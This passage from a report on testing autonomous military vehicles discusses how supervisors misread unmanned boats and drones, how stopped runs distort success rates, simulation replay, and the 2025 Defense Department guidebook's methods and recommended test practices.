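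The individual measures come from earlier research, but that does not validate the framework as a whole or show that a measure will work on a particular test range. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on the Trust in Automated Systems Scale, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undo its validation. Strictly speaking, a team that replaces "the system" with "the boat" and drops two items has a new questionnaire. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the concern that surveys made for ordinary automation may miss what is particular to working alongside an autonomous machine.

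That scale, also called the Trust in Automation Scale, dates from 2000 and became the most popular of its kind long before anyone examined it thoroughly. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* has since tested its 12 items and a shorter version in two studies, each with three AI applications. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, is developing a quick measure for test engineers, with questions about the particular machine and task. In the pilot data, scores were higher where they should have been, but some participants appear to have copied and pasted their responses.

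| Measure | What researchers checked | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| TOAST | Agreement with measures of related ideas | Military-affiliated and civilian samples |
| TOAST, by Porter and Fealing | Agreement with actual reliance; they found none | 294 people recruited online |
| Trust in Automation Scale and short form | Statistical quality of the items, and agreement with a separate criterion | Participants in two studies of AI applications |
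| Lee's instrument | Whether scores differ between conditions | Pilot participants |
| HIFuzz | Whether it finds design problems | Two of its own researchers, on one drone system |

Only HIFuzz used a real vehicle, and only for one flight. None of the checks in the table compared a supervisor's score with how often the same supervisor misread a vehicle during a test. A test team could make that comparison by collecting questionnaires and predictions on the same runs, but it would need many supervisors to learn much from it.

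It would help if several teams measured supervisors' understanding in the same way. In *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues observe that many developers use their own test plans and measures, which makes findings hard to compare. Teams would also need to repeat the measurements. In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue that traditional human-factors methods need adapting because AI systems require monitoring and evaluation after they enter service. Teams would need to repeat the measurements within a test campaign too, because a new software version can make a supervisor's earlier score out of date.

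## What misreading does to test results, and how test practice responds

People who decide whether to buy or release a vehicle may read little of a test report beyond the success rate. That rate depends partly on what the supervisors believed during the runs. When a supervisor stops a run, no one sees how it would have ended.

### Fifty runs and four success rates

Suppose a test team sends an unmanned boat past a crewed vessel 50 times. The boat completes 35 runs properly and fails three, and the supervisor stops the other 12. (All these numbers are invented.) The boat's success rate depends on what the evaluator does with the 12:

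| Treatment of the 12 stopped runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 35 / 50 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 35 / 38 | 92% |
| Replay them in simulation, which suggests that 7 would have succeeded | 42 / 50 | 84% |
| Count them all as successes | 47 / 50 | 94% |

Leaving the stopped runs out means assuming that about 11 of the 12 would have succeeded, the same proportion as among the completed runs. That is unlikely, because the supervisor stopped them when something looked wrong. Counting them all as failures means assuming that the supervisor was right every time. If the specification requires 80% success, the same 50 runs produce a fail when stopped runs count as failures and a pass when they are left out. The developer will prefer to leave them out, so the team should choose a rule before the first run.

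Replay gives a more believable figure, but 50 runs is still a small sample. Even if the replay is right about all 12 stopped runs, the 95% confidence interval around 84% extends from about 71% to 92%. More runs would narrow that interval, but if the supervisor kept stopping about a quarter of them, testers would still have to decide how to score the stopped runs.

### What replay has to assume

To replay a stopped run, engineers restore the software to its state just before the stop and continue the run in a simulator. The sensor data recorded after that point are of little use because the boat was stopping. The simulator therefore has to generate what the radar and cameras would have detected, including the spray and wakes that may have caused the odd behaviour.

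The engineers also have to assume how the crewed vessel would have moved, since its skipper might have held course or slowed down on seeing the boat come closer. The software has to be the same version, with the same stored contacts and timers, because a difference of half a second could change which contact it reacts to. The simulator will lack any fault that nobody has modelled, such as the take-off fault that Chambers and colleagues saw in their drones outdoors but never in simulation.

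A test team can check its replays by starting one partway through each of the 38 completed runs and comparing the simulated ending with the real one. If the replays show success in two of the three runs that actually failed, nobody should trust replays of the stopped runs. A good result is less conclusive, because three failures are too few to show that the simulator can reproduce failures in general.

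Recording only a yes or no for each run also makes the replay look more certain than it is. The engineers could instead replay each stopped run 100 times with slightly different waves and timing. The boat might succeed in 90% of the repetitions for six of the runs, in 40% for four, and never for the other two. The expected number of successes is 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 7, as before, but the evaluator can see that four runs could easily have succeeded or failed.

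### Why stopping a safe run may have been right

The supervisor didn't have the replay when deciding whether to stop each run, so even if seven of the stopped runs would have succeeded, stopping them was not necessarily a mistake.

Let *p* be the probability of a collision, judged from what the supervisor could see, *C* the cost of a collision and *c* the cost of losing a run. If stopping is itself safe, the supervisor should stop the boat when

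*p × C > c*, or *p > c / C*.

If a lost run wastes £5,000 of range time and a collision costs £2 million, the threshold is 0.25%. A supervisor who correctly puts the risk at 1% should therefore stop the boat, even though 99 out of 100 such runs would have ended safely. When collisions are this expensive, a good supervisor will make many stops that turn out to have been unnecessary. (The sum is different when stopping is dangerous, as it was for WK050, whose pilot cut the engine in the air.)

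A stop also does not prove that the supervisor misread the boat. Suppose the supervisor recorded a reason for each stop. In four of the seven safe runs, the supervisor expected the boat to hold its course when it was about to turn away. In two, the supervisor thought the boat would probably pass clear but did not want to risk it. In the seventh, a yacht had strayed into the test area. Only the first four were misreadings. The five stops that did prevent a failure may include others, since a supervisor can be right to stop a boat but mistaken about what is wrong with it.

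The evaluator therefore needs to record separately what the boat would probably have done, whether the stop was reasonable at the time, and what the supervisor believed. The evaluator should use only the first to calculate the boat's success rate.

### Completed runs with the wrong explanation

Misreadings are harder to find in completed runs than in stopped ones, because a stop leaves an entry in the log, while a completed run has an outcome that nobody has an obvious reason to question.

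For example, one of the boat's three failures might be a run in which the link dropped while the boat was in hold mode. The boat stayed put, as designed, but the supervisor reported that the lost-link response had failed. If the evaluator accepts the report, engineers may waste days looking for a fault or "repair" a behaviour that somebody chose for a good reason.

Simply deleting the failure would be a mistake too. In a developmental test, the boat should pass on that point because it met its specification. In an operational test, if trained sailors keep mistaking the response for a breakdown, the evaluator should report that as a problem with the system.

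Lucky successes are more dangerous. Suppose that in four of the 35 successful runs the boat never detected the crewed vessel, whose skipper slowed down to let the boat pass. On the map this looked like a normal crossing, and the supervisor wrote "kept clear correctly". Then at most 31 of the successes are evidence that the boat can avoid traffic. The supervisor has also learned to trust an ability the boat did not use, and in service other skippers may not slow down.

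An evaluator who watches only from outside can't reliably find such cases. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (IDA, 2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues note that when a machine responds badly, an observer does not know whether the sensor was at fault or the machine failed to perceive something, reasoned badly about it or chose a poor action. Their examples are two Teslas that hit stationary fire engines while on Autopilot, and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian with a safety driver on board. When they wrote, investigators had not yet settled whether the causes were hardware failures, software defects or deliberate design choices.

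More test runs will not solve the problem, according to the same paper. An autonomous vehicle can meet too many combinations of inputs, memory and mission for testers to try them all, and testers do not know enough about how often each will occur to draw a representative sample. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers need to see how the system makes its decisions as well as how its missions end.

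### What testers asked for before 2025

The US military's test specialists had been discussing these problems since at least 2015. That year, the Defense Department's developmental test office sponsored a workshop to identify the challenges of testing autonomous systems, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page that uses the department's newer name, the Department of War. The office sponsored more workshops in 2019 and 2022 to collect lessons learned and best practices. It then planned a guidebook to cover problems including human-machine teaming, data, safety and designing systems so that people can test them.

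*Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report by ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the US government, summarises what participants said at a January 2021 workshop. They thought the greatest challenge in developing autonomous systems was the lack of attention to the people who use them. They said developers often treated the operator as an afterthought, or as something that held the machine back.

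Several of the report's recommendations bear directly on misreading. ARLIS wants testers to measure what matters for the mission, not just what is easy to measure, such as an algorithm's speed. It also wants test conditions to match the conditions of use, and developers to tell users plainly where a system is still weak. It expects users to push a system past its limits even when they know those limits, so it wants procedures for recovering afterwards.

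The report's main example of distrust is two DARPA tools for planning air operations, which their intended users never adopted. Anecdotally, one of the main reasons was that operators did not understand or trust the tools' plans. The report does not give the quality of the plans, so the operators may have been right not to trust them. The workshop is evidence that experts recognised the problem, but not of how often it affects a test.

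ARLIS also proposes simulating operators so that testers can explore rare situations cheaply, but says this should never completely replace tests with real operators. Simulated operators are a poor way to discover misreadings, because they can misunderstand a vehicle only in ways their programmers have allowed for, and the most useful misreadings to find are those nobody expected.

### The 2025 guidebook

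The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* was due in 2024 and came out in September 2025. It is separate from the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems and is mainly for independent government test teams. Its chapters on people and on running tests contain recommendations but no results from trials of the methods.

The department admits that its models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It considers questionnaires about users' opinions insufficient, and says that reaction time and accuracy may also miss important parts of human performance. There are few experienced operators or past operations to learn from. Testers' own displays often show the system's status, priorities and actions unclearly. Designers may provide the data that the machine needs but neglect what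 its human teammates need. The department warns that people may then expect the system to do things it cannot, and trust it too much or too little.

For vehicles with a supervisor, the department advises testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds well. This is sensible, but test teams also need to find out how supervisors interpret a vehicle that has raised no alarm, like the robot in the third simulated tunnel. The department notes that its measures depend on people being fairly predictable and system behaviour being stable, and that both conditions may fail under stress.

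Three of its methods for running a test bear most directly on misreading:

| Method | What it reveals to the test team | What it costs | Limits the department admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive instrumentation, which records the system's perception, reasoning and plans | Whether a problem began in the sensors, the code, the algorithm or the training data | Specialist engineering inside the vehicle's software, and tools to analyse the data | The data may overwhelm the team, and may still not make an AI component understandable |
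| Test user interface, a set of controls and displays for testers | How the vehicle and its operators respond to faults and changes that testers introduce | Expensive design and difficult maintenance | Introduced events may not capture the complexity of real conditions |
| Runtime assurance, an independent monitor that can take over | When the vehicle behaves abnormally or reaches a safety limit | Computing power, and more software for the team to verify | It is hard to define the safety limits and check them in real time |

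#### Recording what the vehicle perceived

Cognitive instrumentation would help most with the lucky successes. If the boat's record contains no contact at the time of a crossing, the boat cannot have given way to the other vessel. The record would also settle most arguments about why the boat turned, by showing the contact it was avoiding and the routes it evaluated.

However, the department calls the method an emerging solution and says resources for it are lacking. It refers readers to research on explainable AI instead and accepts that testers may need such tools as well.

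Test teams also have to ask for these records early. Engineers must build the instrumentation into the vehicle, and the Department of Defense warns elsewhere in the guidebook that vendors may claim key data are proprietary and refuse to share them with government evaluators. Even with good records, most explanations will arrive after the run, and at sea it can take a long time to work out what they mean. The method is therefore more useful for correcting the evaluation than for helping the supervisor during the run.

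#### Creating events on purpose

A test user interface lets the team create odd events instead of waiting for them. The team can insert a false contact 280 metres ahead of the boat, alter a sensor reading or introduce a software fault, and record what the boat and the supervisor each do. Because the team knows exactly what it introduced, it knows part of the correct explanation for the boat's behaviour before the run begins. It can also repeat the event with a different supervisor, which is rarely possible with a real wake.

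The department wants the same interface to give operators suitable controls and displays, and suggests using it to train them. That may save money, but if operators learn the vehicle from a screen full of internal data, the team will not know how well they understand it without that screen.

#### Letting a monitor take over

A runtime assurance monitor is deliberately simpler and more predictable than the software it watches. Lutz, Damico and colleagues describe one such system, TACE, which puts a "watchdog" on board autonomous aircraft during live tests on military ranges.

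A monitor could reduce the number of stopped runs. If it always turns the boat away at 100 metres, the supervisor can let a doubtful manoeuvre continue up to that point, and more runs will finish. The monitor will still cut some runs short, and the evaluator will have to decide how to score them. But the monitor's takeovers are easier to reproduce in simulation than a supervisor's, because it applies the same rule every time, whereas a supervisor may stop a boat earlier after a bad day.

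Monitors also give supervisors more to misread. A sudden turn might come from the boat's own software or from the monitor, and the two may respond differently to the next command. If the display does not show which is in control, the monitor has introduced another hidden mode. Supervisors may also relax, as one did in Brisbane because he knew other people were watching the robots. The department expects a good monitor to increase people's trust that the vehicle won't do anything dangerous, but that trust is justified only for the dangers the monitor checks.

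#### Improvement that comes from the supervisors

The guidebook also recommends plotting failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and using the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. The Department of Defense warns that most statistical models for making this prediction do not account for changes in the environment. Changes in the supervisors can also distort the trend.

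Suppose the team repeats the 50 runs with the same boat and software. The supervisors now know the boat better and let the seven safe runs continue, but still stop the five that would have failed. The result is 42 successes, three failures and five stops. If stops count as failures, the success rate has risen from 70% to 84%, and a manager looking at the curve would conclude that the boat was improving quickly. New supervisors could bring the rate back down to 70%. The team can avoid misreading the curve by plotting stops separately from failures and marking when the supervisors or the software changed.

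### Deciding when a vehicle must explain itself

Instrumentation gives engineers more data than any supervisor could read during a run, so somebody has to decide which parts of it the supervisor needs. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, offer a way to do this before anyone builds the display. They wrote 17 questions for designers to work through with future users of a group of drones. Four concern explanations:

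- In what concrete situations would people need a drone to explain itself?
- Why is an explanation necessary there?
- What information should it contain?
- When might a person override the drone's decision after reading the explanation, and how?

One of the researchers' own scenarios shows how useful the questions can be. A drone normally flies home when its battery runs low, but in discussions with the US Navy about people who fall overboard, the researchers found an exception. If a drone has found someone in the water and no other drone or rescuer is nearby, it should stay, land on the water when its battery runs out, and serve as a beacon.

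A supervisor who knows only the normal rule would see that the drone had a low battery and was not coming back, and would probably suspect a fault. The explanation would have to include the person in the water, the lack of other help and the plan to land. If a rescue boat that the drone did not know about was two minutes away, the supervisor might override the decision by restoring the drone's permission to fly home.

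Agrawal and colleagues link each answer to part of a formal model of the system. In that model, every autonomous decision must produce both an action and a reason, which the software can later turn into an explanation. A test team could use the same list as a set of checks, recording for each situation whether the explanation appeared, whether it agreed with the log, and whether the supervisor then correctly predicted the drone's next action.

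The method has had little testing. The researchers developed it from five uses of drones, mostly worked out within their own group, and then applied it to a sixth, firefighting. For firefighting, they answered the questions themselves, using notes from earlier brainstorming sessions with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. They acknowledge that they had not yet used the questions in live sessions or built the resulting designs into physical drones.

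The first question is also the hardest, because people must foresee what will surprise them. Probably nobody at a Watchkeeper design meeting asked for an explanation of a bounce 90 metres above the ground. The list should therefore grow during a test campaign, with a new entry for each misreading found in the logs that no existing explanation would have prevented.

### Testers who know more than the operators will

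All these methods could make the test team very good at understanding the vehicle without helping the people who will use it later.

Suppose the unmanned boat turns away from a wake again. The engineering screen shows a weak contact that comes and goes, and the engineer says "it's only the wake". The supervisor lets the boat carry on, the run succeeds and the evaluator records that the supervisor understood the turn. A year later, a sailor sees the same turn at night, with only an AUTO label to go on and nobody to ask. The sailor may stop the boat or warn another ship about a vessel that does not exist. The test result was accurate for a supervisor with an engineer and an extra screen, neither of which was part of the system the navy bought.

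US law recognises part of this problem in its definition of operational testing, which ARLIS quotes. The definition requires a field test to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". Sparrow and colleagues think that experiments during design and development also need actual operators or close substitutes, because designers do not yet have a theory for dividing work between people and autonomous machines. If typical users are first involved in the operational test, the display may by then be expensive to change.

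An operator who has used the same boat for six months may predict its behaviour better than an engineer who has spent that time changing it. Operators also know things about the sea and its traffic that the developers may not. But they gain this experience after the decision to accept the boat, so the test has to show whether people can use it safely while they are still learning.

One inexpensive check would be to seat a future operator in another room during developmental runs, with only the display that the navy will receive and no access to the engineers' voice channel. The operator would write down what the boat was doing and what they expected it to do next, but would have no control over it, so a mistake would do no harm. If the supervisor in the control room explained 18 of 20 turns correctly and the operator explained 9, the team would know that something in the control room was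 making a large difference. The team could then add information to the operator's display one piece at a time to see which pieces helped. The two people would also differ in experience, so it would be better for them to swap places for half of the runs.

### Practices for a test campaign

Before each run, the supervisor and the engineer can separately write down what the vehicle will do at the main planned events, for example when another vessel crosses its path. They should do this before discussing the run, since people who work together can easily adopt each other's opinions, as the gunners at Fort Carson may have done. If their answers differ, the team has found a possible misunderstanding before the vehicle leaves the dock. If only the supervisor is wrong, the display or the training may need work. If both are wrong, the developers do not fully understand their own vehicle, and more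 training for supervisors would not fix that. Written predictions cannot cover unplanned events, so the team will still need to ask some questions during the run.

Planned changes of condition test different abilities depending on whether the supervisor knows about them. If the team announces that it will cut the link, it learns whether the supervisor remembers the lost-link response. If it cuts the link without warning, it also learns whether the supervisor notices. If every change in a campaign is on the supervisor's run sheet, the results will make supervisors look better than they are. The test director, range safety officer and safety operator must always know what is coming, and the team should agree beforehand when these three will step in.

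In a set of 20 runs, the team might cut the link with warning in five, without warning in five and not at all in ten, in random order. The comparison would be rough, because even if the supervisor identified all five announced cuts, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if they identified no more than one of the unannounced cuts. Bainbridge also warned that artificial failures can make operators distrust the automation. Cutting a real link probably harms trust less than displaying a false alarm, because the vehicle's response is genuine and the supervisor can learn from it.

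After every intervention, the supervisor should record what they saw, what they expected to happen next, how sure they were and why they acted. They should do this within a minute or two if the vehicle is safe, and before anyone looks at the logs or runs a replay. A form with a single box for "safety" would not distinguish a supervisor who expected a collision from one who merely did not want to risk it. If these records and the written predictions take five minutes a run, they will add about four hours to a campaign of 50 runs.

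A software update should come with a description of what supervisors will see, such as "the boat now gives way at 500 metres instead of 300". Programmers repeat old tests after changing code to check that they haven't broken anything, and the Department of Defense recommends including failure cases in those tests. A test team can similarly recheck its supervisors' knowledge by asking the same ten prediction questions after each update. It can also let supervisors watch the changed behaviour in simulation before they judge it on the water. It should keep the results for different software versions separate.

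These practices have very different amounts of support:

| Practice | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written predictions before a run | A Brisbane supervisor mispredicted robots that he knew well, and this came out only in an interview | Proposed from the evidence, not tested as a routine |
| Announced and unannounced changes | Sarter and Woods exposed pilots' misunderstandings with planned events | Tested in a flight simulator; proposed for live runs |
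| A logged reason for each intervention | Interviews in Brisbane revealed haste, caution and bad moods | Tried in interviews after missions; proposed as a log entry |
| Retraining after software updates | Students needed practice before they benefited from extra information | Proposed; the experiment did not change the automation |
| Cognitive instrumentation and a test user interface | Guidance from the Department of Defense | Recommended |
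| Runtime assurance | The watchdog that Lutz and colleagues describe | Developed for live tests; effect on supervisors' understanding not established |
| Questions about when to explain | Two scenarios worked out by Agrawal and colleagues | Tried on paper |

A test team could improve on this evidence without a separate experiment by asking for written predictions before a randomly chosen half of its runs, then comparing how often the supervisor's explanations did not match the logs in each half. Writing a prediction might itself make supervisors watch the vehicle more closely. That would be a good reason to keep the practice, but operators who do not write predictions would then probably understand the vehicle less well than the test results suggest.
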